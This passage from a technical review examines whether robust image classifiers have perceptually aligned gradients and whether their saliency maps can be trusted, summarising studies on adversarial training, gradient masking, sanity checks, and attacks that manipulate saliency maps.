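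Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to the choice of perturbations. People ignore small changes to pixel values, so a model that has learned to ignore them shares this invariance with human vision. This could explain why the noise disappears from the gradient, but not why the rest looks like an object. Tsipras and colleagues judged the gradients by eye and described their experiments as exploratory.

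Adversarial training is not the only way to get the effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the tests with randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+u)].$$

They took a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained on noisy images but not on adversarial ones, and estimated the smoothed gradient by averaging the gradients at 20 noisy copies of each image. They then used PGD to change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40, which is about 0.1 per pixel value if spread evenly. The results resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. With more noise (σ = 1), PGD tended to produce one coherent object, and with less noise (σ = 0.25), it produced fragments scattered over the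 image. Images made from scratch often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

SmoothGrad, a well-known method for cleaning up the saliency maps of ordinary networks, also averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. But here the average is the true gradient of the smoothed classifier, which is the one with the robustness guarantee. Smoothing therefore changes the model as well as its saliency map.

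### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction are natural images. Srinivas and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. A small step along the surface turns one natural image into another, for example by moving a dog's ear, while a step off it adds a pattern that no photograph would contain.

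At any image, the gradient g is the sum of a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. If we add Gaussian noise u with a small standard deviation σ, the output changes by about g·u, and the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average squared change is σ²‖g_off‖². As the noise shrinks to zero, therefore,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\;\to\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

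The ratio on the left is small when the model is more robust off the manifold than on it. The ratio on the right is small when the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold and so looks like a natural change to the image. Srinivas and colleagues' first theorem is that these two conditions are equivalent.

Suppose images have only two pixels, which are always equal. The manifold is the diagonal line in a plane. One model outputs the first pixel and another outputs the average of both, so they agree on every real image. If an attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the first model's output falls by 0.1 and the second model's output stays the same. The first model's gradient is (1, 0), which points partly off the diagonal, while the second model's is (½, ½), which points along it.

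The theorem does not establish which models are robust off the manifold. Standard robust training treats all directions alike, so it is not obvious that it would favour any. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the preference comes from the classification loss. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits into two parts, λ‖g_on‖² and λ‖g_off‖². A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing g_on eventually lowers accuracy, while reducing g_off does not lower accuracy on real images. In the two-pixel example, the penalty favours the average, whose gradient has a squared length of ½ instead of 1. The average also has the less sparse gradient, so alignment does not depend on the sparsity that ℓ∞ attacks produce.

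A gradient could lie on the data manifold and still highlight the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of the image that depends on the class, from the distractor, the part that is independent of it. They prove that the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for the data, contain only signal. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that people see gradients as aligned exactly when those gradients contain only signal.

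Nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, but its gradient is related to something that can be estimated. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, which points in the direction that makes an image more typical. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

so the ideal classifier's gradient is the difference between the score for one class and the score for all images. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide estimates of these scores. If D(x) is the denoised version of a noisy image x, the score is (D(x) − x)/σ².

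Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients of ResNet18 networks with the score for the image's class, using a similarity measure based on another neural network. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, noise and ℓ2 adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. They found three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** With little or no robust training, the networks were accurate but responded more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. Their gradients bore little resemblance to the score.
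- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more robust training, the response to off-manifold noise fell, while the response to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Accuracy remained high, and the gradients resembled the score most closely.
- **Excessive robustness.** With still more, the networks also stopped responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less similar to the score again.

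The pattern was the same across the training methods. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness, but on a version with 64-by-64-pixel images it fell again in excessively robust models. In another test, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

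"Excessive robustness" here means that the output hardly changes. A model with constant output would be perfectly stable in this sense, but its gradient would be zero and its robust accuracy no better than guessing. So the third regime does not show that models with very high robust accuracy lose their alignment. The explanation also depends on the claim that robust training in deep networks favours off-manifold robustness, which is supported by experiments but not proved. And with many varied classes, as in ImageNet, the background may carry information about the class, so there may be no distractor for the gradient to exclude.

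### Small gradients and gradient masking

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, changed the gradient directly. Their method, input-gradient regularisation, minimises

$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\|_2^2,$$

where H is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had introduced it in 1992 for other purposes. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* compares it to ridge regression on the model's local linear approximation. It slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, whereas adversarial training with a one-step attack nearly tripled it.

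Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on letters in various fonts (notMNIST). They attacked each network with adversarial examples made against itself and against each of the others. An adversarial example made against one model often fools another, which is called transferability. The regularised networks withstood transferred one-step attacks best at large budgets, while adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better at small ones. But the regularised networks were still vulnerable to examples made with their own gradients, and those examples also fooled all the other networks.

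They also asked 11 people which digit they saw in altered images that the networks had misclassified. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target digit for 16.4% of the images made against the regularised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, and the differences in how often people found the networks' mistakes unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. But the results suggest that attackers more often had to change the digit itself to fool the regularised network.

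The penalty limits the size of the gradient but doesn't directly constrain its appearance. Small gradients limit the damage a small attack can do whether or not people can read them, so this experiment can't show that readable gradients cause robustness.

Any defence that changes the gradient is also hard to evaluate, because most attacks follow the gradient. A model whose gradients are zero or misleading can seem robust even though small harmful perturbations still exist. This is called gradient masking. Ross and Doshi-Velez found a clear case in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. The method divides all class scores by a temperature, in this case 50, before the softmax during training, but not at test time. If the correct class led by 10 after this division in training, it leads by 500 at test time. The gradient of the loss scales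 with the probability left for the wrong classes, which is then about e^(−500), or 10^(−217). The computer rounds this to zero, so the one-step attack leaves the image unchanged.

On MNIST and notMNIST, this happened to most examples. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations from another model, or targeted a particular wrong class, the distilled networks did no better than ordinary ones and often did worse.

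Gradient masking is likely if transferred examples do more harm than direct attacks, or if a one-step attack does more harm than PGD. The most convincing test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. AutoAttack is not adaptive, but it is more reliable than PGD alone when gradients are masked, because it includes attacks that need no gradients. Direct attacks harmed the regularised networks more than transferred examples did, so these networks do not show the first of the two signs of masking. For adversarially trained models, Tsipras and colleagues count alignment as evidence against masking. Following the gradient leads to images of other classes, so the gradient gives an attacker useful directions.

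### Training gradients to match a target

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the appearance of the gradient from its size. For each training image they prepared a target map I(x), and they trained networks to minimise

$$\ell(f(x),y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(g_y(x),I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\|g_y(x)\|,$$

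where g_y is the gradient of the correct class's score. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target map, and the third penalises its length. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with values close to the average set to zero.

The controls were maps from an ordinary network, maps with randomly shuffled pixels, and a penalty on gradient size with no target. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with ℓ∞ budgets. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table had 84% to 86% accuracy on unchanged images, except for the ordinary one (95%) and the adversarially trained one (90%).

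| Training | MNIST, 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Size penalty, no target | 60.6% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled maps | 54.4% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 56.0% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network | 66.9% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2) | 73.0% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Much of the gain at the smaller budgets comes from smaller gradients, because even shuffled maps helped. But the content of the maps also mattered. When Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels on MNIST, robust accuracy fell as they shuffled more, even though the gradients also became smaller, which by itself should have raised accuracy.

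It is less clear that interpretability causes the robustness. The useful maps came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied part of its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps, which are easier to read, usually worked better than the robust network's plain gradients. Still, maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones on CIFAR-10, even with SmoothGrad. Noack and colleagues did not present the method as a practical defence, since it needs a robust model to begin with. PGD alone is also a weak check for gradient masking.

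Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the robust teacher. Their loss includes a term for every class t, not only the correct one:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big].$$

The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so the added term depends only on its direction. The networks are trained without perturbed images. In the simplest version, the target g(x,t) is the difference between a picture that represents class t and the image x. The picture may be an arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the image in the class most similar to x. In the more principled version, the target is the difference between two diffusion scores given by Bayes' rule above.

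Ganz and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unchanged images | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
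| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Gradient alignment brought considerable robustness under a strong attack, but with diffusion targets it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, this method kept 66.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.3% for the better adversarially trained network. Robustness also rose with λ. When Ganz and colleagues added the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under ℓ∞ attack and from 57.4% to 62.7% under ℓ2 attack.

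This is the best evidence that changing the gradients can make a model robust, but the simple targets raise doubts about why it works. One target for "horse" was r − x, the difference between an arbitrary picture r of a horse and the input image x. This is a strange standard for what would make every image look more like a horse, yet it gave 46.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attack. The difference is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so if the gradient of the "horse" score aligned perfectly with it everywhere, the score would depend only on the distance between x and r. Such a score changes gradually in every direction, which would make the classifier harder to fool even if the pictures were meaningless to people.

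Ganz and colleagues also illustrate their method with points on a line in a plane. An ordinary network classified all test points correctly but got none right under attack, because its decision boundary ran close to the line. With aligned gradients, the boundary moved away from the points and accuracy under attack rose to 75.5%. Here "aligned" means pointing along the line the data lie on, so the example demonstrates off-manifold robustness and doesn't involve human perception.

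They argue that, unlike their method, penalties on gradient size neither promote nor exhibit perceptually aligned gradients. The evidence is against this claim. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that such a penalty made gradients more readable, and Srinivas and colleagues measured a closer resemblance between the gradients and the score.

### Explanation-guided training in 2026

Explanation-guided training adds a loss term that steers a saliency map towards regions that should matter. Two methods from 2026 combine it with adversarial training, so their results depend on both.

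Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's internal feature maps. One part of their loss keeps both the prediction and the heat map stable under PGD attacks. Another pulls the heat map towards a greyscale version of the image, used in place of human annotations. A third trains the network on blends of two images from the same class.

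They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight data sets, four of everyday photographs and four from wildlife cameras, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. On LabelMe, one of the photograph sets, their method kept 55.7% accuracy, while the best of the other methods kept 7.3%. Tests with one part of the method removed show which parts produce this robustness. The table averages their figures over the seven harder data sets, leaving out Caltech101, on which even the ordinary network kept 38.5%.

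| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 12.8% |
| Full method without the adversarial part | 17.4% |
| Full method without the grey-image target | 52.5% |
| Full method | 50.5% |

The adversarial part accounts for most of the robustness, and the grey-image target slightly reduces it on average. The target also had mixed effects on the heat maps. When Chen and colleagues removed the highlighted regions, the predicted probability fell further with the target on four of the eight data sets and less on the other four. A grey image is a doubtful guide to what matters because it favours bright areas. A black cat in the snow would count as less important than the snow. Their method was also more robust than the alternatives to three other types of attack, including one that uses a diffusion model. On the wildlife images, however, its accuracy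 fell to between 10% and 20% under PGD with the largest budgets.

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. They flag a feature as spurious if LIME ranks it highly but a reference network does not, if its gradient is large, or if its rank changes a lot under small perturbations. They then mask the flagged features, penalise their gradients and add adversarial examples from a one-step attack.

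On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, their ResNet-18 kept 71.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 42.0% and 23.1%. PGD lowered accuracy slightly more than the one-step attack, as expected if the gradients are not masked. But this budget is about a third of the usual 8/255. Since the full method includes adversarial training, we can't tell from the comparison with the baseline whether LIME helped.

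Wang, Nayyem and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. To calculate it, they set the gradients of spurious features to zero because training has made them small. But many tiny gradient values can add up, so an attacker can still use those features, and the bound guarantees less than it appears to.

### Implication, correlation or common cause

Robustness and gradients that resemble objects do not logically imply each other. A classifier with constant output is perfectly stable, but its gradient is zero everywhere. A linear classifier w·x + b can have weights w that form a clear picture of an object and still not be robust. Changing b moves the decision boundary but not the gradient, so the gradient does not show how far an image is from the boundary. We can therefore place the boundary just beyond the images of one class, so that the model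 classifies them correctly but a tiny perturbation changes its answer.

The evidence supports the claim that making a model robust generally makes its gradients resemble objects, and there is a plausible mechanism for this. Adversarial training, smoothing and gradient penalties work in different ways, and none of them directly rewards object-like gradients, yet all of them produce such gradients in accurate models. Experimenters changed how they trained the networks and the gradients changed as a result, so this is more than a correlation between existing models.

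The evidence that object-like gradients bring robustness comes mainly from Ganz and colleagues, who changed the gradients without using adversarial examples or a robust teacher and tested the result with AutoAttack. The other studies used weaker attacks or did not separate the effect of alignment from other sources of robustness. All the studies relied on general-purpose attacks, so an adaptive attack could still lower the measured robustness. On present evidence, training the input gradient in this way causes some robustness, but it is uncertain whether the resemblance to objects is the reason.

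A common cause would fit both directions. If a model ignores changes that take an image off the data manifold, many small attacks fail and the gradient has to point towards other natural images. This would also explain why the grey-image target of Chen and colleagues added no robustness, since a coarse heat map can cover the right region while the network remains sensitive to pixel patterns within it. Noack and colleagues' shuffled maps do not settle whether resemblance to objects itself brings robustness, because shuffling a map destroys both its smoothness and its meaning. A better control would train gradients towards patterns that are as smooth as photographs but show nothing recognisable. If networks trained this way were just as robust, the resemblance to objects would be a side effect.

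## Whether a clear saliency map can be trusted

People trust the saliency maps of robust models more than those of ordinary ones. In the survey by Bhusal and colleagues, the students also used the same five-point scale to rate whether each map made them trust the model's classification. The average rating was 2.02 for maps from ordinary networks and 3.08 for maps from adversarially trained ones. This trust is justified only if the maps are faithful, they change little between nearly identical images, and an attacker can't choose what they show.

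### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. The networks they used included Inception v3, an ImageNet model, and smaller ones for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the wrong labels, which it could do only by memorising them. If a map explains what a network has learned, both changes should alter it.

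| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Heat map from the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradient times pixel value, or times change from a baseline | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Gradient with negative values set to zero at every ReLU unit | Map barely changes |

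The outline remains in gradient × input maps because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the model computes. For a white digit on a black background, even a random network therefore produces a map in the shape of the digit. Guided backpropagation makes very sharp maps, but theoretical work that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that it partly reconstructs the input image. They also ran an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

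The plain gradient passed both tests, so the clear gradients of robust networks are not the same kind of artefact. But passing only shows that a map depends on the model. The map may still highlight the wrong pixels.

Failing the test is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that if each picture contains a single object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, so the method can fail. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

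### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

Removal tests check a saliency map's faithfulness by hiding its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the network's output falls. However, the output may fall only because an image with holes is unlike anything in the training data. To address this, researchers train a new network on the altered images or fill the holes with plausible values.

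Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested saliency maps by retraining networks on images with some pixels removed. They first adversarially trained small CIFAR-10 networks with a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and ranked the pixels of every image by the loss gradient or by gradient × input. They then replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels with a constant value, trained three new networks at each level and averaged their accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy a lot when the highest-ranked pixels are removed (Remove and Retrain, or ROAR) and preserve it when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed (Keep and Retrain, or KAR). They scored each ranking against a random one.

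Both scores generally rose with larger training budgets, except in KAR for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes gradients reflect the network's internal representation better as well as look clearer. But accuracy on unchanged images fell almost steadily as the scores rose, with the same exception.

The results also depended on the norm of the attack used in training. For a given gradient quality, ℓ2-trained networks lost less accuracy when quality was measured with ROAR, and ℓ∞-trained networks lost less when it was measured with KAR. Kim and colleagues infer that ℓ2 training is better at highlighting important pixels and ℓ∞ training at identifying unimportant ones. This fits how the gradients looked, which was smooth after ℓ2 training and sparse but broken up after ℓ∞ training.

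Retraining is an imperfect test of faithfulness because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Suppose two patches of an image each reveal the class, and the original network uses only one. A faithful map highlights that patch. When it is removed, the new network learns to use the other patch, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly.

Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, a test that replaces removed pixels with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, and does not require retraining the model. The score is the average fall in the model's output, so higher is better.

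| Data set | Plain gradient, ordinary | Plain gradient, adversarial | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | Integrated Gradients, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The removal score improved on two data sets for Integrated Gradients and on one for the plain gradient. The scores were not compared with a baseline that removes pixels in random order, so they also depend on how easily each network's output falls when any pixels are removed. In the survey, which used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the students' trust in the plain gradient maps rose by a full point, although the removal score fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

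### Maps that fall on the right part of the image

Another approach is to compare the map with the part of the image that ought to matter. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs from the ten-class STL-10 data set, with 40 images per class at each of three levels of model confidence. For six saliency methods and three architectures, they divided the average score of the object's pixels by that of the background pixels.

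This ratio was higher for PGD-trained networks than for ordinary ones with every method except guided backpropagation. In the robust networks, it also rose with the model's confidence, and the rise was significant for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Santos and colleagues therefore consider these three methods the most reliable. Adebayo and colleagues reached partly different conclusions. Grad-CAM passed their tests, but the outlines in gradient × input maps remained visible even with random weights. The two studies apply different standards, and a method can place high scores on the object partly because it copies the image.

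Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their results appear to conflict with those of Mazda Moayeri and colleagues, who reported that adversarial training increases models' sensitivity to the background relative to the foreground. Santos and colleagues object that Moayeri's study gave no uncertainty estimates and seems to have covered few settings for robust networks. But their own evidence about what the models use comes from saliency maps, so it assumes that the maps are faithful.

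In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with bone X-rays. They took five robust ImageNet models and an ordinary one, and trained only the last layer of each on 9,246 X-rays to tell fractured bones from healthy ones. Orthopaedic surgeons (the abstract mentions one, the text two) marked the regions that mattered for the diagnosis in 69 images. The last two columns of the table give the share of marked points that fell within the top 5% of each map's pixels. A random map would cover about 5% of the marked points.

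| Model | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy under PGD, 4/255 | Points covered, plain gradient | Points covered, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 29.1% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 3.6% |

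Every robust model covered more of the marked points than the ordinary one, but coverage did not always increase with robustness. The fourth most robust model had the highest coverage with the plain gradient. The models also differ in architecture, and the ordinary one was the least accurate on unchanged images, so robustness may not explain the whole gap.

A saliency map that agrees with surgeons is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model made its prediction. If a model recognised fractures by the plaster casts in some of the pictures, a faithful map would highlight the cast and score badly on agreement with surgeons. It would be more useful to a hospital than a map that highlighted the fracture anyway.

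### Stability under noise

Bhusal and colleagues measured the stability of saliency maps in two ways, one of which was input-side stability. They added random noise that did not change the predicted class and compared the structure of the saliency maps before and after. Adversarial training made these two maps more similar on all three data sets, and blurring the internal feature maps increased the similarity further.

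For output-side stability, they compared the change in the map with the change in the model's class scores:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,c\big)}.$$

Here φ is the map, z is the list of class scores, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map changes a lot while the scores change little. These are the values for the plain gradient, where lower is better:

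| Data set | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser but reduces their output-side stability. The formula may produce part of this effect, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training makes the scores change less. If an ordinary network's map changes by 20% and its scores change by 2, the ratio is 0.1. If a robust network's map changes by 10% and its scores change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, so the robust network is rated less stable even though its map changed less. Sparse maps also have many entries close to zero, and dividing by these inflates the numerator.

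*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that two images can look alike to people and still produce very different outputs in a fragile network, so their saliency maps should differ too. It proposes comparing maps only between inputs with similar outputs, so that the evaluation of an explanation method does not depend on the model's adversarial robustness.

Researchers can also train models directly to produce stable maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to keep their maps consistent when the image is mirrored. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised a stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, but slightly reduced accuracy. *TriGuard* (2025) found that steadier maps also did better in removal tests with a small MNIST network. Steadier maps can't do better in general, because an edge detector's maps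 are stable too.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

Random noise is a mild test, since an attacker can look for the perturbation that changes the map most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks of this kind. In general form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x)\big)\quad\text{while the predicted class stays the same},$$

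where D measures the difference between two maps. An ordinary attack pushes the image across the decision boundary. This one, as *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) explains, moves it along the boundary on the same side. It worked against the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. The maps shifted to features that people would not consider important, although the perturbation was imperceptible and the label did not change.

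Such perturbations can exist because the score and its gradient depend on δ in different ways. If g is the gradient at x and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then for small δ

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)\approx g+H\delta.$$

The attacker wants a small change δ to the image for which g·δ is close to zero and Hδ is large, where g is the gradient of the score and H is its Hessian. An image with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions at right angles to g, so the attacker has many to choose from. In a two-pixel example, the score f = x₁ + 50x₂² has gradient (1, 0) when x₂ = 0, so the map highlights only the first pixel. Raising x₂ to 0.02 raises the score by just 0.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2) and the second pixel ranks highest.

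In this example, each map exactly describes the model's sensitivity at its own image. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise note that their attacks do not prove that the saliency methods are broken. A map can be both faithful and unstable if the model's sensitivity changes over tiny distances. Such a map is a poor summary of how the model treats images of that kind.

### Changing the prediction but not the map

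Some security researchers hoped that maps would expose attacks, because an ordinary adversarial example usually produces a map very different from the original. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can avoid this by adding the map to the objective:

$$\min_{x}\;\ell_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x),\,c_t\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\phi(x)-m_t\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

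The first term pushes the prediction towards the attacker's chosen class c_t, and the second pulls the map towards a chosen map m_t, such as the map of the unchanged image x₀. They optimised this objective with PGD and assumed that the attacker knows the classifier and the saliency method.

"Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire" tests an attack that changes a network's prediction while keeping its saliency map close to the original. The experiments covered two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each, and four saliency methods: the plain gradient, a heat map similar to Grad-CAM (CAM), a search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score (MASK), and a separate network trained to predict the map (RTS). The attack made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for 96% to 100% of the images, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. The overlap between the highlighted regions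 of the original and attacked maps, divided by their combined area, averaged above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. On a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, this ratio averaged above 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues blame a gap between prediction and interpretation: the map describes only part of what the classifier does. To test this, they chose the target class at random and used a random rectangle or circle as the target map. The attack still produced the chosen class for at least 99% of the images. With CAM, the maps after the attack differed from the random target by 0.04 per pixel on average and from the original map by 0.50. With the plain gradient, the differences were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attacker had less control over the map. This may be because the gradient comes directly from the classifier's output, though differences in scale between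 the maps may also contribute.

One detection method simplifies each image, for example by smoothing it, and flags the image if the prediction changes. Smoothing caught 98.6% of the attacks on MASK at first, but only 16.5% after Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack. Showing several kinds of map might also help, because an image made to fool one saliency method rarely fools another. But an attacker who knows all the methods could try to optimise the image to fool them all.

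The attacker may also be the model's owner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes how a model can discriminate on real data without this showing in explanations from LIME or from SHAP, a related method that scores features by their average contribution. Both methods probe the model with artificially altered inputs, so an owner can train the model to discriminate on real inputs but not on altered ones.

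### Curvature and smoothing

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in 2019 for why small perturbations can change a map so much. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises it, the output of a ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, so its gradient, and with it the map, is constant within each piece and jumps at the border with the next. At a larger scale, many small jumps in the gradient amount to a strongly curved output surface.

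A one-layer model f(x) = h(w·x) shows how curvature limits the change. Its gradient is h′(w·x)w, so between x and x′ only the factor h′ changes. This factor changes by at most the largest value of |h″| times the change in w·x, which is itself at most ‖w‖‖x′ − x‖. Bhusal and colleagues use this to derive the bound

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\max|h''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

For a ReLU unit there is no such bound, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus when computing the map:

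$$s_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is at most β/4. Halving β therefore halves the bound in the one-layer model. SmoothGrad has a similar effect because it averages the gradients of the pieces around the image.

Replacing ReLU with softplus makes a saliency map steadier, but the map then describes a smoothed network instead of the one that makes the predictions. Softplus differs from ReLU by up to 0.69/β at each unit, so a smaller β makes the maps steadier and the smoothed network less like the original. Using the smoothed network for the predictions as well, as randomised smoothing does, removes this mismatch.

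Smoothing also helps attackers. They need second derivatives to follow the gradient of a saliency map, and these are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack on the plain gradient failed for this reason until they used a smooth substitute for the slope of ReLU. A test that skips this step could therefore make a map look more secure than it is, much as gradient masking makes predictions look more robust than they are.

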